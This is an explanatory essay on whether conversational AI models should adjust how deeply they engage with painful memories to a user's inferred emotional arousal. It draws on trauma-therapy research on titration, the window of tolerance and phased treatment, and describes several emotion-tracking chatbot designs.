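# Pacing emotional depth in AI conversation by tracking user arousal and regulation

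## What pacing emotional depth means

Pacing emotional depth means matching how far a conversation goes into painful material to how much emotion the person can handle at that moment. Trauma therapists often work this way. Conversational AI models such as ChatGPT and Claude now take part in many similar conversations, and whether they should pace them too is an open question. A model usually has less information than a therapist because it receives only the user's text.

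Suppose a man tells a chatbot at half past one in the morning that when he was seven, he spilled a jug of milk, and his father put him out of the house. He sat on the back step until dark. He says it was nothing, but he can't sleep because he keeps thinking about it. The model can reflect the story back to him, ask about it, or interpret it. It can also help him calm down and leave the story alone until morning.

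### A scale of interpretive depth

Reflection, question and interpretation differ in interpretive depth, which is how far a reply goes beyond what the user said. The psychologist Clara Hill's model of helping skills, which many trainee counsellors learn, provides a scale for this depth. *Training Undergraduate Students to Use Insight Skills* (Hill, Spangler and colleagues, 2014) describes the model's three stages. In exploration, the helper builds a relationship and draws out the client's story with open questions, restatements and reflections of feeling. In insight, the helper offers a new perspective by challenging a discrepancy in the client's views, interpreting, or talking about the relationship between helper and client. In action, the helper turns to change through relaxation, new behaviour, rehearsal and decisions.

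| Level | What the reply does | A reply to the man on the step | Hill's stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection | Puts the user's content or feeling in other words | "You sat out there until dark, and tonight it has come back." | Exploration |
| Inquiry | Asks for more and adds no claim | "What do you remember about the step?" | Exploration |
| Challenge | Sets two things the user said against each other | "You call it nothing, and it is keeping you awake." | Insight |
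| Interpretation | Proposes a meaning or cause the user did not state | "Perhaps you learned that evening how little it took to lose your place." | Insight |

The most important distinction is between restating and explaining. *Move by Move* (Baldo, Pitorro and colleagues, 2026) sorts what therapists do into ten "moves". A reflection adds no new explanatory claim, whereas an interpretation offers the therapist's own hypothesis about meaning, function, cause or pattern. Five licensed psychologists independently applied the scheme to human and machine-generated sessions. Their agreement, on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was 0.71 for inquiry, 0.65 for reflection, 0.45 for interpretation and 0.34 for challenge. Rarity accounts for some of the gap, because such measures tend to fall for labels that seldom occur. Even so, experts find deeper moves such as interpretation and challenge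 harder to recognise than shallower ones, and anyone who wants a model to avoid the deeper moves will have the same difficulty.

Counsellors seem to treat interpretation as guesswork. *Metadiscourse in helping strategies*, an analysis of written replies from Chinese online counselling, found that hedges such as "may" were among the three most common devices in interpretations but infrequent in most other kinds of reply. Engineers who borrow Hill's model can leave out its insight stage. *Constructing and applying a multi-turn psychological support dialogue corpus* lists Hill's stages as exploration, comfort and action, replacing insight with comfort, although it keeps interpretation as one of six reply types.

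The scale has limits. Hill and colleagues teach the insight skills late because these require a foundation of exploration skills and, for interpretation, some knowledge of theory. They want trainees to notice how clients react, but the stages include no rule about how agitated a client may be before the helper should stop interpreting, and pacing adds one. Interpretive depth also differs from emotional intensity. The question "What did you feel when the door shut?" makes no claim, but it could upset the man far more than a tidy theory about his father.

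Containment, which means steadying a person and narrowing what they must face at once, is separate from depth rather than its lowest level, below reflection. Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, rated 8,930 replies that a GPT-5.6 model wrote to Reddit posts by people venting or seeking advice. One cluster of behaviours, which they call Soothe, included containment, naming feelings as understandable, and affirming the person's worth. Another, Reframe, included alternative interpretations, explanations of the person's reaction, and gentle pushback. The two clusters were moderately correlated (0.31), so replies that soothe more also tend to reframe somewhat more. These were single replies to single posts, and Reframe is only a rough stand-in for interpretive depth, but they show that a model can do both in one message.

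Endorsement, by contrast, means agreeing with the user's account of who or what is to blame. If the man went on to write that his father had ruined his life, "that sounds terribly lonely" would acknowledge the feeling, while "yes, he did" would endorse his claim. Chi and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.04) between endorsement and soothing, so a warm reply may or may not include endorsement.

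### Arousal and the window of tolerance

Pacing also depends on the state of the person receiving the reply. Arousal is how activated someone is, from drowsy or numb at one end to agitated at the other. Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant the feeling is. It varies separately from arousal, so terror and elation are both high in arousal but differ in valence. Regulation is a person's ability to change the strength or course of their own emotion. Someone in hyperarousal is too activated to think clearly, and someone in hypoarousal has shut down or gone numb. Dissociation often comes up alongside hypoarousal. Psychology Tools' *Affect Regulation / Emotion Regulation*, a catalogue of materials for clinicians, describes it as a shift of attention away from the present moment.

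Two diagnoses recur in the research. The American Psychological Association's *Guidelines for Working with Adults with Complex Trauma Histories* (2024) describe post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) as repeated, intrusive traumatic memories together with avoidance, negative thoughts and emotions, and hyperarousal. Complex PTSD adds lasting trouble regulating emotion, a negative view of oneself and disturbed relationships. Hyperarousal is a persistent symptom in the diagnosis, but in a discussion of pacing it means a state that someone may enter and leave within one conversation. The man on the step may have neither condition. The same guidelines cite research in which at least two in three people worldwide experience a traumatic event at some point, so painful memories are far more common than the disorders.

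Clinicians usually explain pacing with the window of tolerance, which the psychiatrist Daniel Siegel introduced in *The Developing Mind* (1999). The window is the range of arousal within which a person can feel and think at the same time. Hyperarousal, above the window, brings panic, irritability and impulsive acts, while hypoarousal, below it, brings numbness and withdrawal. Psychology Tools' *Window Of Tolerance*, a handout with notes for therapists, adds that the window's width varies with stress and fatigue, and that practice and treatment can widen it. *Autonomic dysregulation and the window of tolerance model* (Corrigan, Fisher and Nutt, 2011) interprets self-harm and drug use as attempts to control a nervous system that reminders of trauma easily push to extremes. The model also implies that a person below the window may need gentle activation rather than calming.

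The window of tolerance is a clinical concept that Psychology Tools itself calls a metaphor, and attempts to measure it remain modest. Löffel's bachelor's thesis, *Measuring the Window of Tolerance in Student's Daily Life* (2022), claimed to be the first empirical measurement, more than twenty years after Siegel's book. The width of the window differed between students and within the same student over time, and both edges rose when the student's arousal rose. If this holds outside a student sample, a helper cannot learn a person's limits once and apply them from then on.

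In *The Arousal Modulation Model Questionnaire (AMMQ)* (D'Antoni, Matiz and Crescentini, 2025), 304 people answered questions built on the same idea. Their answers fell into four groups: an optimal zone, fight or flight, freezing, and a collapse that the researchers call feigned death. People who scored high on the optimal zone reported more well-being and less distress. Scores were stable when people retook the questionnaire (reliability 0.83), which suits a measure of someone's usual tendencies, but pacing requires knowing the person's current state.

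A single line from numb to agitated may also be the wrong model. *Trauma, Hyperarousal, and Sleep*, a review, argues that hyperarousal may not be one state, because bodily activation, watchfulness for threat and emotional reactivity do not always occur together. *Building an Operational Definition of Grounding* describes hyperarousal setting off hypoarousal, so that numbness may appear while arousal is still high. If so, a flat, distant message could come from someone the window model would place at either edge. *Psychometric properties of the International Trauma Questionnaire (ITQ)*, which examined Norwegian patients with trauma histories, concludes that the precise relation between over-activation and shutdown remains unknown. The window is still useful for describing states that clinicians see, but it is a poor specification for software, which would need the edges to be defined.

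### Titration and phases

Discussions of pacing often merge two practices that work over very different timescales. One of them, titration, works over minutes. The therapist approaches a small piece of painful material, checks the reaction, and then goes on, pauses or backs off. With the man on the step, that might mean asking one question about the evening and reading his reply closely. If he answers coherently and wants to continue, the next question can go a little further. If his sentences become fragmented, the conversation returns to the room he is sitting in.

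In phase-based treatment, which takes weeks or months, the patient first learns safety and coping skills and only later works on the memories. Many writers credit the framework to Pierre Janet in 1889, and Judith Herman took it up in 1992. A strict application would rule out working on the memory tonight with the man on the step, however calm he was, because he has not yet done the preparation.

Pacing and sequencing are easy to confuse, but a therapist can do either without the other. One could begin on the traumatic memory in the first session and stop every few minutes to check on the client, or could teach breathing exercises for three months and then go through the memory at one unvarying speed. The American Psychological Association covers both in its third guideline, on sequencing. It describes a first phase of stabilisation and coping skills, a later one for facing the traumatic memories,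 and another for reconnecting with life beyond the trauma. Within the memory phase, it asks therapists to keep the work from becoming unduly distressing by adjusting it to what the client can regulate. It also describes returning to earlier phases when new stresses arise, which makes sequencing harder to distinguish from pacing.

The difference matters because most of the later evidence concerns phases, while a chatbot would mostly need titration. Trials can assign some patients to a course of preparation and others to start on the memory at once. If the second group does just as well, patients like them did not need preparation. They may still have needed minute-to-minute adjustment, since the therapists in both groups could presumably slow down when a patient struggled. A trial in favour of preparation would also not show that a model can judge when to stop asking questions. And a chatbot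 user may never come back for a second phase.

### How many people bring their feelings to a chatbot

Survey estimates of how many people use AI for emotional support vary considerably with the question's wording and who is asked. In *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*, Gawel (2026) reports a study in which nearly a third of adults who used generative AI had turned to it for emotional support, coping advice or other help with their mental health. The share was almost half among users in severe psychological distress, so the people for whom pacing would matter most are also more likely to use AI this way.

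Enock and Margetts (2026) surveyed 2,002 adults in Britain in December 2025 for *Large Language Models in the UK*. They found that 31% of those who used language models at least weekly used them for personal and emotional support, which is about a fifth of the whole sample. The true share of British adults is probably lower. Enock and Margetts recruited through an online panel in which 93% had tried a language model, but they cite a 2026 Ipsos survey for the BBC in which 58% had tried one and 35% used one weekly. If 31% of those weekly users seek support, that is about 11% of adults. Enock and Margetts also asked a broad question, which included help with important decisions.

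Other estimates vary widely. Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues (2026), in *From Chatbots to Confidants*, surveyed 4,641 people in the United States and six European countries and found that adoption of chatbots for emotional support ranged from 20% to 59% depending on the country. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) cites surveys in which 24% of American adults had used chatbots for mental health and 8% of British adults used AI for emotional purposes every week. It also cites Anthropic's estimate that 2.9% of conversations with its chatbot, Claude, are for emotional purposes. The share of conversations can be much lower than the share of people because someone who asks for comfort once a month may ask for help with spreadsheets every day. Yam (2026), in *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness*, found that more Americans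 think chatbots hurt than help the people who use them for social and mental health support.

### The question and four answers

One view is that a conversational model should judge from a user's text how much emotion that person can handle, and set the depth of its replies to match. It should steady the man on the step if he seems overwhelmed or numb, and go further into the memory if he seems able to think about it. Others hold that the model should not hold back, because people can usually bear their own memories and a helper's caution keeps them from work that would do them good. Developers could instead set a fixed limit for everyone, such as allowing reflection and questions but no interpretation of traumatic memories, so that the model doesn't have to guess the user's state. Or the model could ask the man whether he wants to look at the memory tonight or set it aside, and go as deep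 as he chooses.

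## The case for adjusting depth to the user's inferred state

Advocates of adjusting depth think a conversational model should pace its replies the way trauma clinicians pace their sessions, because people now tell it the same things they would tell a clinician, often when they are alone and upset.

### From Janet's stages to Levine's titration

The French psychologist Pierre Janet thought that traumatised people suffer because they cannot integrate the memory of the event into the rest of their lives. In 1989 van der Hart, Brown and van der Kolk described his method as the first attempt at a systematic, phased treatment of post-traumatic stress. *Stabilization and symptom reduction in the treatment of dissociative identity disorder* (Boon and van der Hart, 1996) lists its stages as stabilisation and symptom reduction, treatment of the traumatic memories, and reintegration and rehabilitation.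 Janet stabilised patients first so that they could then face the memory.

The psychiatrist Judith Herman gave the stages of recovery their best-known form in 1992: safety, then remembrance and mourning, then reconnection. She argued that the order matters because a therapy that helps at one stage may do little, or even cause harm, at another. The case for pacing an AI conversation applies the same reasoning to single replies.

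*Ten misconceptions about trauma-focused CBT for PTSD* quotes Herman's description of the stages as "a convenient fiction, not to be taken too literally". Some clinicians nevertheless required patients to complete one stage before starting the next. For dissociative identity disorder, in which a person's sense of self divides into separate identities, a 2011 guideline listed reasons to postpone memory work, including substance dependence and minimal coping skills. Many patients with the disorder had such problems, and *Recent evidence-based developments in the treatment of DID* reports that for a long time only 17–33% of patients moved past stabilisation. Therapists now start memory work sooner and combine it with stabilisation.

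As therapists applied the treatment phases less strictly, they relied more on judgement within the session. *A group-based approach to stabilisation and symptom management*, which concerns refugees and asylum seekers, describes returning often to coping skills during memory work to keep arousal at a level where the work can succeed. Van der Hart (2009) describes a treatment in which the therapist ensures that facing a memory never exceeds the patient's capacity to integrate it. Following that rule requires the therapist to watch the patient from minute to minute.

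Peter Levine developed Somatic Experiencing, a therapy centred on watching the person's state. It directs attention to bodily sensations and approaches traumatic memories indirectly, and titration is one of its principles.

*Somatic experiencing* (Payne, Levine and Crane-Godreau, 2015) illustrates the method with Simon, a composite of several clients. Simon is a supermarket manager who had only minor bruises after a motorway pile-up but has swung between anxiety, rage and depression for four months. In the first session the therapist offers him a choice of chairs and asks how his body feels as he settles. He relaxes, then tenses and asks whether they should be talking about the accident. The therapist promises to get to it soon and brings him back to the feeling of ease. He cries a little and says a load has come off him.

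The therapist waits because fear would otherwise probably raise Simon's arousal, cloud his thinking, and bring on intrusive memories. The added distress would then feed the fear until useful work became difficult. Payne and colleagues call the movement between activation and calm "pendulation", and they warn that too much of either interrupts recovery. Their method therefore does not justify endless soothing, and they agree with Simon that he cannot avoid the accident indefinitely.

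The support for this method is uneven. Payne and colleagues do not offer Simon's case as evidence. They also wrote that they knew of no peer-reviewed studies of Somatic Experiencing, but their *Corrigendum* (Payne, Levine and Crane-Godreau, 2015) lists several they had overlooked, including four outcome studies of its use after natural disasters. *Veterans' experiences of somatic experiencing and prolonged exposure therapies* reports that the therapy has reduced PTSD symptoms, but finds no rigorous research supporting its claims about releasing stuck energy and reconnecting people with their bodies. The treatment may well help for reasons other than titration.

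### What the 2024 guideline recommends

Advocates of pacing can also cite Guideline 3 of the American Psychological Association's 2024 guidelines on complex trauma, which recommends ordering therapy by the client's readiness and preference. Someone in crisis may need safety planning at once, whereas someone whose life is stable may be able to start on the memories. During memory work, the therapist should respect the client's "emotional, cognitive, and behavioral" capacity, which covers more than arousal. A person may be calm but unable to think clearly about the memory, or able to think about it but likely to drink afterwards.

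The guideline is firmer about titration than about requiring preparation. The American Psychological Association acknowledges a long debate over whether clients should learn coping skills before trauma-focused treatment. It also accepts that trauma-focused treatment has the strongest endorsement for PTSD symptoms whatever the sequence, and that psychologists may consider it first. Christine Courtois and Paul Frewen, the guideline's main authors, gave a stricter summary in the American Board of Professional Psychology's *New Professional Practice Guideline for Adults with Complex Trauma Histories* (2025), where "sequential" means attending to safety, stabilisation and skills before working directly on the trauma. Someone reading only the summary could conclude that preparation always comes first, which the guideline leaves open.

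The complex trauma document is a professional practice guideline, which may rest on consensus and familiarity with the literature. The association's clinical practice guidelines rest on systematic reviews, and its 2017 guideline for PTSD drew on reviews of randomised trials. For the complex trauma guideline, a panel of experts reviewed research in narrative form, citing systematic reviews where they could, surveyed clinicians, and settled points by discussion. Over more than a decade, they reduced 35 draft recommendations to seven. Herman contributed to the guideline, so its support for a phased framework does not independently confirm Herman's ideas. The guideline is good evidence of what experienced trauma clinicians believe, but much weaker evidence that titration improves results.

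### Why a model should check first

To use an interpretation, people have to keep a painful feeling in mind, compare the proposed meaning with what they remember, and reject it if it is wrong. Someone who is overwhelmed can't do this. Suppose the model's reply to the man on the step is that he learned that evening how little it took to lose his place in the family. If he is steady, he can consider this and perhaps reply that his father apologised the next day. If he is panicking, he may simply believe it and lie awake with a worse thought than before. If he has gone numb, he may agree without taking it in.

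Therapy also has limits that a chatbot lacks. A session ends after an hour, the next one is a week away, and the therapist sees what state the client is in when they leave. A model answers within seconds at any time of night. The man could ask for five explanations of his father before two in the morning and then shut the laptop without anyone knowing how he was.

Models also tend to say more than therapists at difficult moments. *Mind Companion* (Kamber, Brogna and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.2 to pick out 320 points in real therapy sessions where clients showed strong emotion. The therapists' replies at those points averaged 30 words, even after the researchers discarded very short ones, while GPT-5.2's averaged 84. Professional psychotherapists who compared a sample of the replies rated the model's longer ones higher, but they were reading at leisure. A frightened client might find an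 84-word reply much harder to absorb.

Advocates conclude from these points that the model should check how the man is doing before it goes deeper. Their best argument is that an unnecessary check does less harm than a badly timed interpretation. A check takes one message, and if he is fine he can say so and go back to talking about his father. An interpretation that makes him panic may ruin his night, and the model can't withdraw it once he has read it. This argument holds even if the window of tolerance is an imprecise theory, as long as some people are sometimes too upset to think. It weakens if the model checks constantly, since a man who is asked every few minutes whether he is all right may begin to think he shouldn't be.

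Human helpers appear to vary their replies in a similar way. *Hear You in Silence* (2026) coded responses in videos of therapy sessions. In one session, the therapist used the downward arrow technique, repeatedly asking what a thought would mean if it were true, and the coders counted 15 responses that clarified or confirmed the client's meaning. In an emotionally intense session about pain and anger, they singled out five "holding" and six "resonating" responses, which they treat as deep support. The contrast fits the argument, but the sessions also used different methods of therapy, so it may reflect the therapists' training as much as the clients' emotion.

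### The estimate-and-adjust loop

A system that paces its replies can run the same loop on every message. It estimates the user's state, smooths the estimate so that one odd message does not change it too much, chooses a strategy and writes the reply. It then uses the user's answer to make the next estimate.

Mind Companion shows how the estimating and smoothing can work. It is an animated talking character that Kamber and colleagues designed for use under a clinician's supervision. The system converts speech to text, and a language model scores the text from 0 to 1 on anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. It has no separate score for arousal. For each emotion, the system then updates a running value for the session:

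new session state = 0.6 × current reading + 0.4 × old session state

The latest message counts for somewhat more than everything before it. Suppose a user's fear starts at 0.30, two frightened messages each score 0.9, and then a short, flat message scores 0.2.

| Message | Fear reading | Calculation | New session state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frightened | 0.9 | 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.30 | 0.66 |
| Frightened | 0.9 | 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.66 | 0.80 |
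| Short and flat | 0.2 | 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.80 | 0.44 |

Without smoothing, the value would have jumped to 0.9 and then dropped to 0.2. The rule softens both changes, but the effect of the fear fades quickly, and a second flat message would return the value to 0.30, where it began. Under a slower rule, the fear would affect the value for longer, but the value would also take longer to respond to new fear.

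Each score affects replies one turn late, because Mind Companion analyses a message while writing the answer to it. The reply to the flat message would therefore use the earlier value of 0.80, and the 0.44 would affect only the reply after that. At the end of a session, the system also updates a long-term state, giving the session's final value a weight of 0.4. If this user stopped after the flat message, the next session would start with fear at about 0.36, a value that barely reflects the two frightened messages.

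Even with smoothing, a system can switch back and forth between strategies. *Aura* (Schuchert and Holz, 2026) addresses this in a system that reads confusion, frustration and boredom from a webcam and adapts its explanations. The system uses one threshold to start an intervention and another to end it, and waits at least three seconds between changes. Schuchert and Holz tested it with 20 people on learning tasks, which provides little evidence about emotional support, but the method would transfer. A chatbot might start steadying the user when fear rose above 0.7 and stop only when it fell below 0.4 (these thresholds are invented). In the example, it would start after the second frightened message and continue through the first flat one.

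#### Choosing a strategy

The system then has to use its estimate to decide how to reply. *ER-EDF* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this for speech with a table of strategies. It follows the psychologist James Gross's account of emotion regulation, in which a person identifies an emotion, selects a strategy and carries it out. One model labels the emotion in the speaker's voice, and a fixed list converts the label into valence and arousal. The list treats anger and fear as negative with high arousal, disgust as negative with medium arousal, and sadness as negative with low arousal. The table then supplies a strategy, which the system passes to a second model as an instruction.

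| Valence | High arousal | Medium arousal | Low arousal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | De-escalate | Validate and support | Validate |
| Positive | Share the joy | Maintain | Maintain |
| Mixed or unknown | Follow the content of the conversation | Follow the content of the conversation | Follow the content of the conversation |

To de-escalate, the model acknowledges the speaker's concrete concern calmly and briefly, avoids copying hostile wording, and may offer one manageable next step. To validate, it acknowledges the experience and gives the speaker time with it before trying to fix anything. *PAIR* (2026), a companion that also draws on Gross's work, similarly uses emotional intensity to guide the balance between immediate relief and reappraisal.

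Jin and colleagues compared their system with the same models given a general instruction to be empathetic. Across five models, reviewers preferred the system's replies about 82% of the time on one set of dialogues and 79% on the other. Further tests on one model suggest that the rules helped more than the emotion labels. They scored how closely the emotional wording of the model's replies matched that of reference replies. On one dataset, the labels alone scored −0.0225, the rules alone 0.0011, and both together 0.0122. Replacing the predicted labels with correct ones did not improve the score, which was 0.0070.

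That result is encouraging because it suggests a model may not need to read emotion perfectly to respond well. But one dataset comes from the sitcom *Friends* and the other from acted dialogues, and another model wrote the reference replies. Reviewers judged which reply was more empathetic, and nobody measured whether a distressed person became steadier.

ER-EDF also has no rule for when a user is ready to go deeper, so a designer who wanted to pace depth would have to add one. Its table covers when to calm someone and when to acknowledge a feeling, but no cell allows the model to propose a hidden meaning or ask a harder question about the past. Mind Companion does have a deeper mode, which it enters once it has gathered enough information. It first explores six psychological processes, such as acceptance and attention to the present, and moves to targeted intervention after detecting at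 least one example related to each. It then stays in that mode unless a therapist resets it. Kamber and colleagues give the model the emotion scores as background, but a high fear score does not delay the change, so the system could start intervening even when the user was frightened.

Chi and colleagues rate containment on a scale that illustrates what replies at the calming end might look like. A single reassuring phrase scores 2 out of 4. To score 3, a reply must reduce what the person has to handle now, as in "None of this has to get solved tonight. Rent is Friday's problem." A reply that leads the person through slow breathing, or through another sustained, structured way of slowing down, can score 4. For the man on the step, a level 3 reply might tell him that he doesn't have to decide tonight what the evening meant.

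#### A loop designed for trauma

The most complete version of the loop exists only as a proposal. *MindGap* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) describes a phone app for PTSD patients referred by a clinician. During intake, the app builds a six-level ladder of prompts from the patient's own triggers. For a combat veteran, the lowest level is thinking briefly about the word "deployment", and the highest is imagining riding towards an uncertain stretch of road.

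After each prompt, the app asks whether the feeling is pleasant, unpleasant or neutral. It then classifies the patient's activation as within tolerance, approaching the upper edge, or beyond it. While the patient stays within tolerance, the questions can go deeper in stages. The patient names the feeling, then notices that it arises within them, and may finally consider "What does this feeling seem to believe about this situation?" The patient interprets the feeling, so the conversation can reach a deep subject without the app doing so.

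If activation approaches or passes the upper edge, the app stops the exercise. It asks the patient to notice their surroundings, slow their breathing and name five things they observe, then moves to a lower level. It moves up a level only after three stable sessions in a row. The app therefore adjusts depth over minutes and progresses cautiously over days or weeks. Bandara and colleagues outline a randomised trial but report no results, so MindGap shows that engineers can turn the clinical idea into a procedure, but not yet whether patients do better with it.

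### When numbness looks like calm

The worked example has a serious flaw because the system can mistake numbness for calm. Its fear score fell from 0.80 to 0.44 after one short, flat message. The user may have calmed down, but a user who had gone numb might write the same message and get the same score. The system could then become less cautious when the person was least able to respond. For example, a user who writes "ok. whatever" after two frantic paragraphs may not be ready for a question about childhood.

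The same problem affects the choice of strategy. ER-EDF classes neutral speech as low in arousal and continues the conversation naturally, without added reassurance or validation. That suits someone discussing dinner, but it would miss a speaker whose voice had gone flat from shock. MindGap's ordinary categories describe only the upper edge of the window. Its design treats response patterns that suggest dissociation as acute distress but has no category for milder numbness, so a shut-down patient would either trigger the crisis procedure or be classed as within tolerance.

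Advocates can answer that the previous message matters as much as the current one. Mind Companion's reply model receives the whole transcript along with the scores, and ER-EDF can pass on the speaker's previous state, so either might detect that the flatness came on suddenly. A designer could also treat a steep fall in fear as a reason to check how the user feels. MindGap already asks patients at the start of each session to rate their activation and choose words for their bodily sensations. A similar question in the middle of a conversation might show whether the user feels better or feels nothing. These systems assume that a model can reliably tell the difference from text alone, but their designers have not yet shown that it can.

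Therapists face the same uncertainty, even though they can observe far more. Simon's therapist could see raised shoulders, shallow breathing and a clenched jaw. Payne and colleagues still write "I imagine" when they describe what the therapist thinks Simon feels, to mark each reading as a guess that may need correcting. A model could likewise check its guess by asking "Has this eased, or have you gone a bit numb?" and letting the user's answer override the score.

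### When the system detects a crisis

Mind Companion stops adjusting and immediately ends the conversation when it detects suicidal thoughts or an intention to self-harm. It shows emergency hotline numbers, and the user cannot talk to it again until a clinician has reviewed the case. For active delusions, hallucinations or mania, it gives a fixed reply that talking to the AI may not be helpful right now, but the user may try to continue. The classifier is meant to distinguish a present danger from a past or managed one, so someone who mentions a schizophrenia diagnosis and takes medication for it should be able to continue.

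Kamber and colleagues intend the system for clinics, where someone is available to lift the lock. A general chatbot usually has no such person, so the same rule could leave a frightened user with a phone number and no way to resume the conversation. MindGap's design is less abrupt because the app continues to offer stabilising support while it directs the patient to a clinician or crisis service. Neither team has tested its crisis procedure with patients.

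## The case against holding back

Opponents of pacing think caution about depth is itself harmful, because a helper who keeps steering someone away from a painful memory may leave them more afraid of it. Much of their clinical support comes from a dispute over whether patients with complex PTSD must stabilise before they work on their memories.

### The 2016 critique of required stabilisation

In 2012 the International Society for Traumatic Stress Studies published guidelines that recommended phased treatment for complex PTSD, starting with stabilisation. Four years later the Dutch psychologist Ad de Jongh and 20 co-authors challenged this advice. They included Edna Foa and Patricia Resick, who had each developed a leading trauma-focused treatment, so the group had expertise but also an interest in defending such treatments.

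De Jongh, Resick and colleagues (2016), in *Critical Analysis of the Current Treatment Guidelines for Complex PTSD in Adults*, examined the research behind requiring this first phase. They found no rigorous research showing that patients do badly without it, that going straight to the memory is too risky or ineffective for them, or that memory work succeeds significantly more after preparation. Meanwhile, the requirement makes some patients wait for a treatment that might help them, and others never get it. The researchers concluded that the guidelines might be "too conservative".

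This argument puts the burden of proof on whoever wants the delay, but showing that preparation is useless requires a direct comparison. Later trials, including *Phase-based treatment versus immediate trauma-focused treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder* (van Vliet, Huntjens and colleagues, 2021), made that comparison and found no advantage from preparing first.

De Jongh, Bicanic and colleagues (2019) restated the case with more data in *The Current Status of EMDR Therapy*. In EMDR, or eye movement desensitisation and reprocessing, patients recall a traumatic memory while making guided eye movements. The paper cited a meta-analysis of 51 randomised trials in which trauma-focused treatments helped people with symptoms typical of complex PTSD. It also cited a trial of people with both PTSD and a psychotic disorder, a group that many therapists would consider too fragile for such treatment.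 The therapists skipped stabilisation and left out EMDR's usual exercise of imagining a safe place. One patient in the EMDR group deteriorated, compared with four in the usual-care group.

Thanos Karatzias, who led that meta-analysis, drew a more cautious lesson from it. In *Treating Adults with Complex PTSD (CPTSD) using a Modular Approach to Treatment*, he and Cloitre emphasise that people with childhood trauma benefited less on every group of symptoms. Both readings can be right, since a treatment can work for these patients and still work less well than it does for others. They might need to learn skills first, or they might need more sessions. The 2019 article suggests the second explanation for an EMDR trial in which a third of patients with childhood trauma were free of symptoms six months later, compared with three quarters of those traumatised as adults. Six sessions may have been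 too few for people with more memories to work through.

### What defenders of phases replied

Marylene Cloitre, who led the 2012 guidelines, had already answered earlier papers by some of the same critics. In *The “one size fits all” approach to trauma treatment*, Cloitre (2015) objected that defenders of phased treatment consider it better but not necessary. Some defenders did call stabilisation necessary. *Phase-based treatment versus immediate trauma-focused treatment*, the 2018 protocol for van Vliet's trial, quotes a claim that without it "no trauma-focused intervention can have a durably positive outcome" in complex PTSD, although the claim allows that the therapeutic relationship can provide stabilisation implicitly.

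To argue that treatment works better in phases, Cloitre compared eight treatments for survivors of childhood sexual abuse. Three of the four largest improvements came from treatments that combined several components in sequence. But the results came from separate trials with different patients, and there were too few trials for a statistical test.

Cloitre defends people's freedom to choose the pace of their own recovery, a point that matters more for chatbots. When a patient declines exposure, therapists may call it avoidance, but the patient may have decided that the benefit wasn't worth the distress. If Cloitre is right, pushing people into emotional depth can be as disrespectful as keeping them out of it.

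The clinician Ricky Greenwald replied to the critique a month later in *Is Stabilization Necessary?* (Greenwald, 2016). Greenwald agreed that resolving a trauma steadies people better than stabilising exercises do, but thought it more useful to ask when patients need preparation. Those with major dissociative disorders or serious difficulties with attachment often do. Weekly therapy can also take months, during which an unsteady patient may lose a job or a relationship. Greenwald's own clinic treats people for two or more consecutive full days, and many patients there skip preparation because less can go wrong in that time. This is one clinic's experience, but it suggests that the need for preparation depends partly on how the treatment is delivered.

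The two sides have since moved closer. Karatzias and Cloitre propose that therapist and patient choose treatment modules together and order them to suit the patient. Drožđek and Rodenburg (2024), in *Healing wounded trees*, describe a growing view that the two approaches overlap, because treatments that go straight to the traumatic memory usually include some work to steady the patient before and after.

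### How avoidance keeps fear alive

When people believe a memory will overwhelm them, they avoid it and feel better at once. The relief encourages them to avoid it again, and they never find out whether they could have borne it. *Exposure to exposure* (Kemp, Benito and colleagues, 2023) describes the result as a "near miss" feeling, in which the person thinks the precaution prevented a disaster. Exposure therapy has people approach what they fear gradually and without the precautions, so they can learn it is less dangerous than they predicted.

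*Ten misconceptions about trauma-focused CBT for PTSD* explains that in PTSD, memories of the worst moments of the trauma remain disconnected from the rest of what the person knows. The person relives those moments as if they were happening now and can't easily recall facts that would correct what they believed at the time. Avoidance keeps the memories in this state. In treatment, the patient recalls the moment, works out what it meant to them, and connects it with information that changes that meaning.

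The man on the step may not have PTSD, but the same process could apply to him. At seven he concluded that his father didn't want him. Suppose he has turned on the television whenever the memory came back, so he has never stayed with it long enough to connect it with his father's apology the next day. If a model suggests a breathing exercise each time he mentions the step, the exercise interrupts the memory just as the television did. He may also take the suggestion as a sign that the memory really is dangerous. *Ten misconceptions* warns that therapists who hold back can suggest to patients that their problems are too severe to face. It also advises against postponing memory work for patients who sleep poorly, since their sleep typically improves afterwards.

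This theory supports letting the man describe the evening and asking him, as these therapists do, "what was the worst thing about that for you?" It gives much weaker support for telling him what the evening meant. Exposure brings people into contact with a memory, whereas he could hear explanations of his father all night without recalling how the step felt. *Ten misconceptions* lists rumination alongside avoidance among the habits that prevent a memory from changing, so a model that answers every "why" could also have that effect.

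### Therapists who protect their clients too much

Therapists can get caught in the same cycle as their patients. Kemp and colleagues cite surveys in which as few as 7% of therapists and patients reported giving or receiving exposure therapy for anxiety disorders, even though it is the best-supported treatment. Fewer than half of the therapists with specialised training had ever used it with suitable patients.

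Other therapists use exposure therapy but weaken it. In one national survey of therapists who treat panic disorder by deliberately bringing on the bodily sensations patients fear, about 40% had patients control their breathing during the exercise, mostly to make it less unpleasant. Kemp and colleagues class this as a safety behaviour by the therapist, along with reassuring the patient, stopping early and apologising for the distress. When nothing bad happens, the therapist credits the precaution and keeps using it.

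A developer who trains a model to steer away from painful memories could make the same mistake. Few conversations would end in obvious distress, but nobody would learn how many would have gone well if the model hadn't steered away.

*Assessing therapist reservations about exposure therapy* (Deacon, Farrell and colleagues, 2013) introduced a questionnaire to measure therapists' negative beliefs about exposure. Therapists with more negative beliefs planned more cautious treatment for a hypothetical client with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Scores were very stable over six months but dropped markedly after a workshop.

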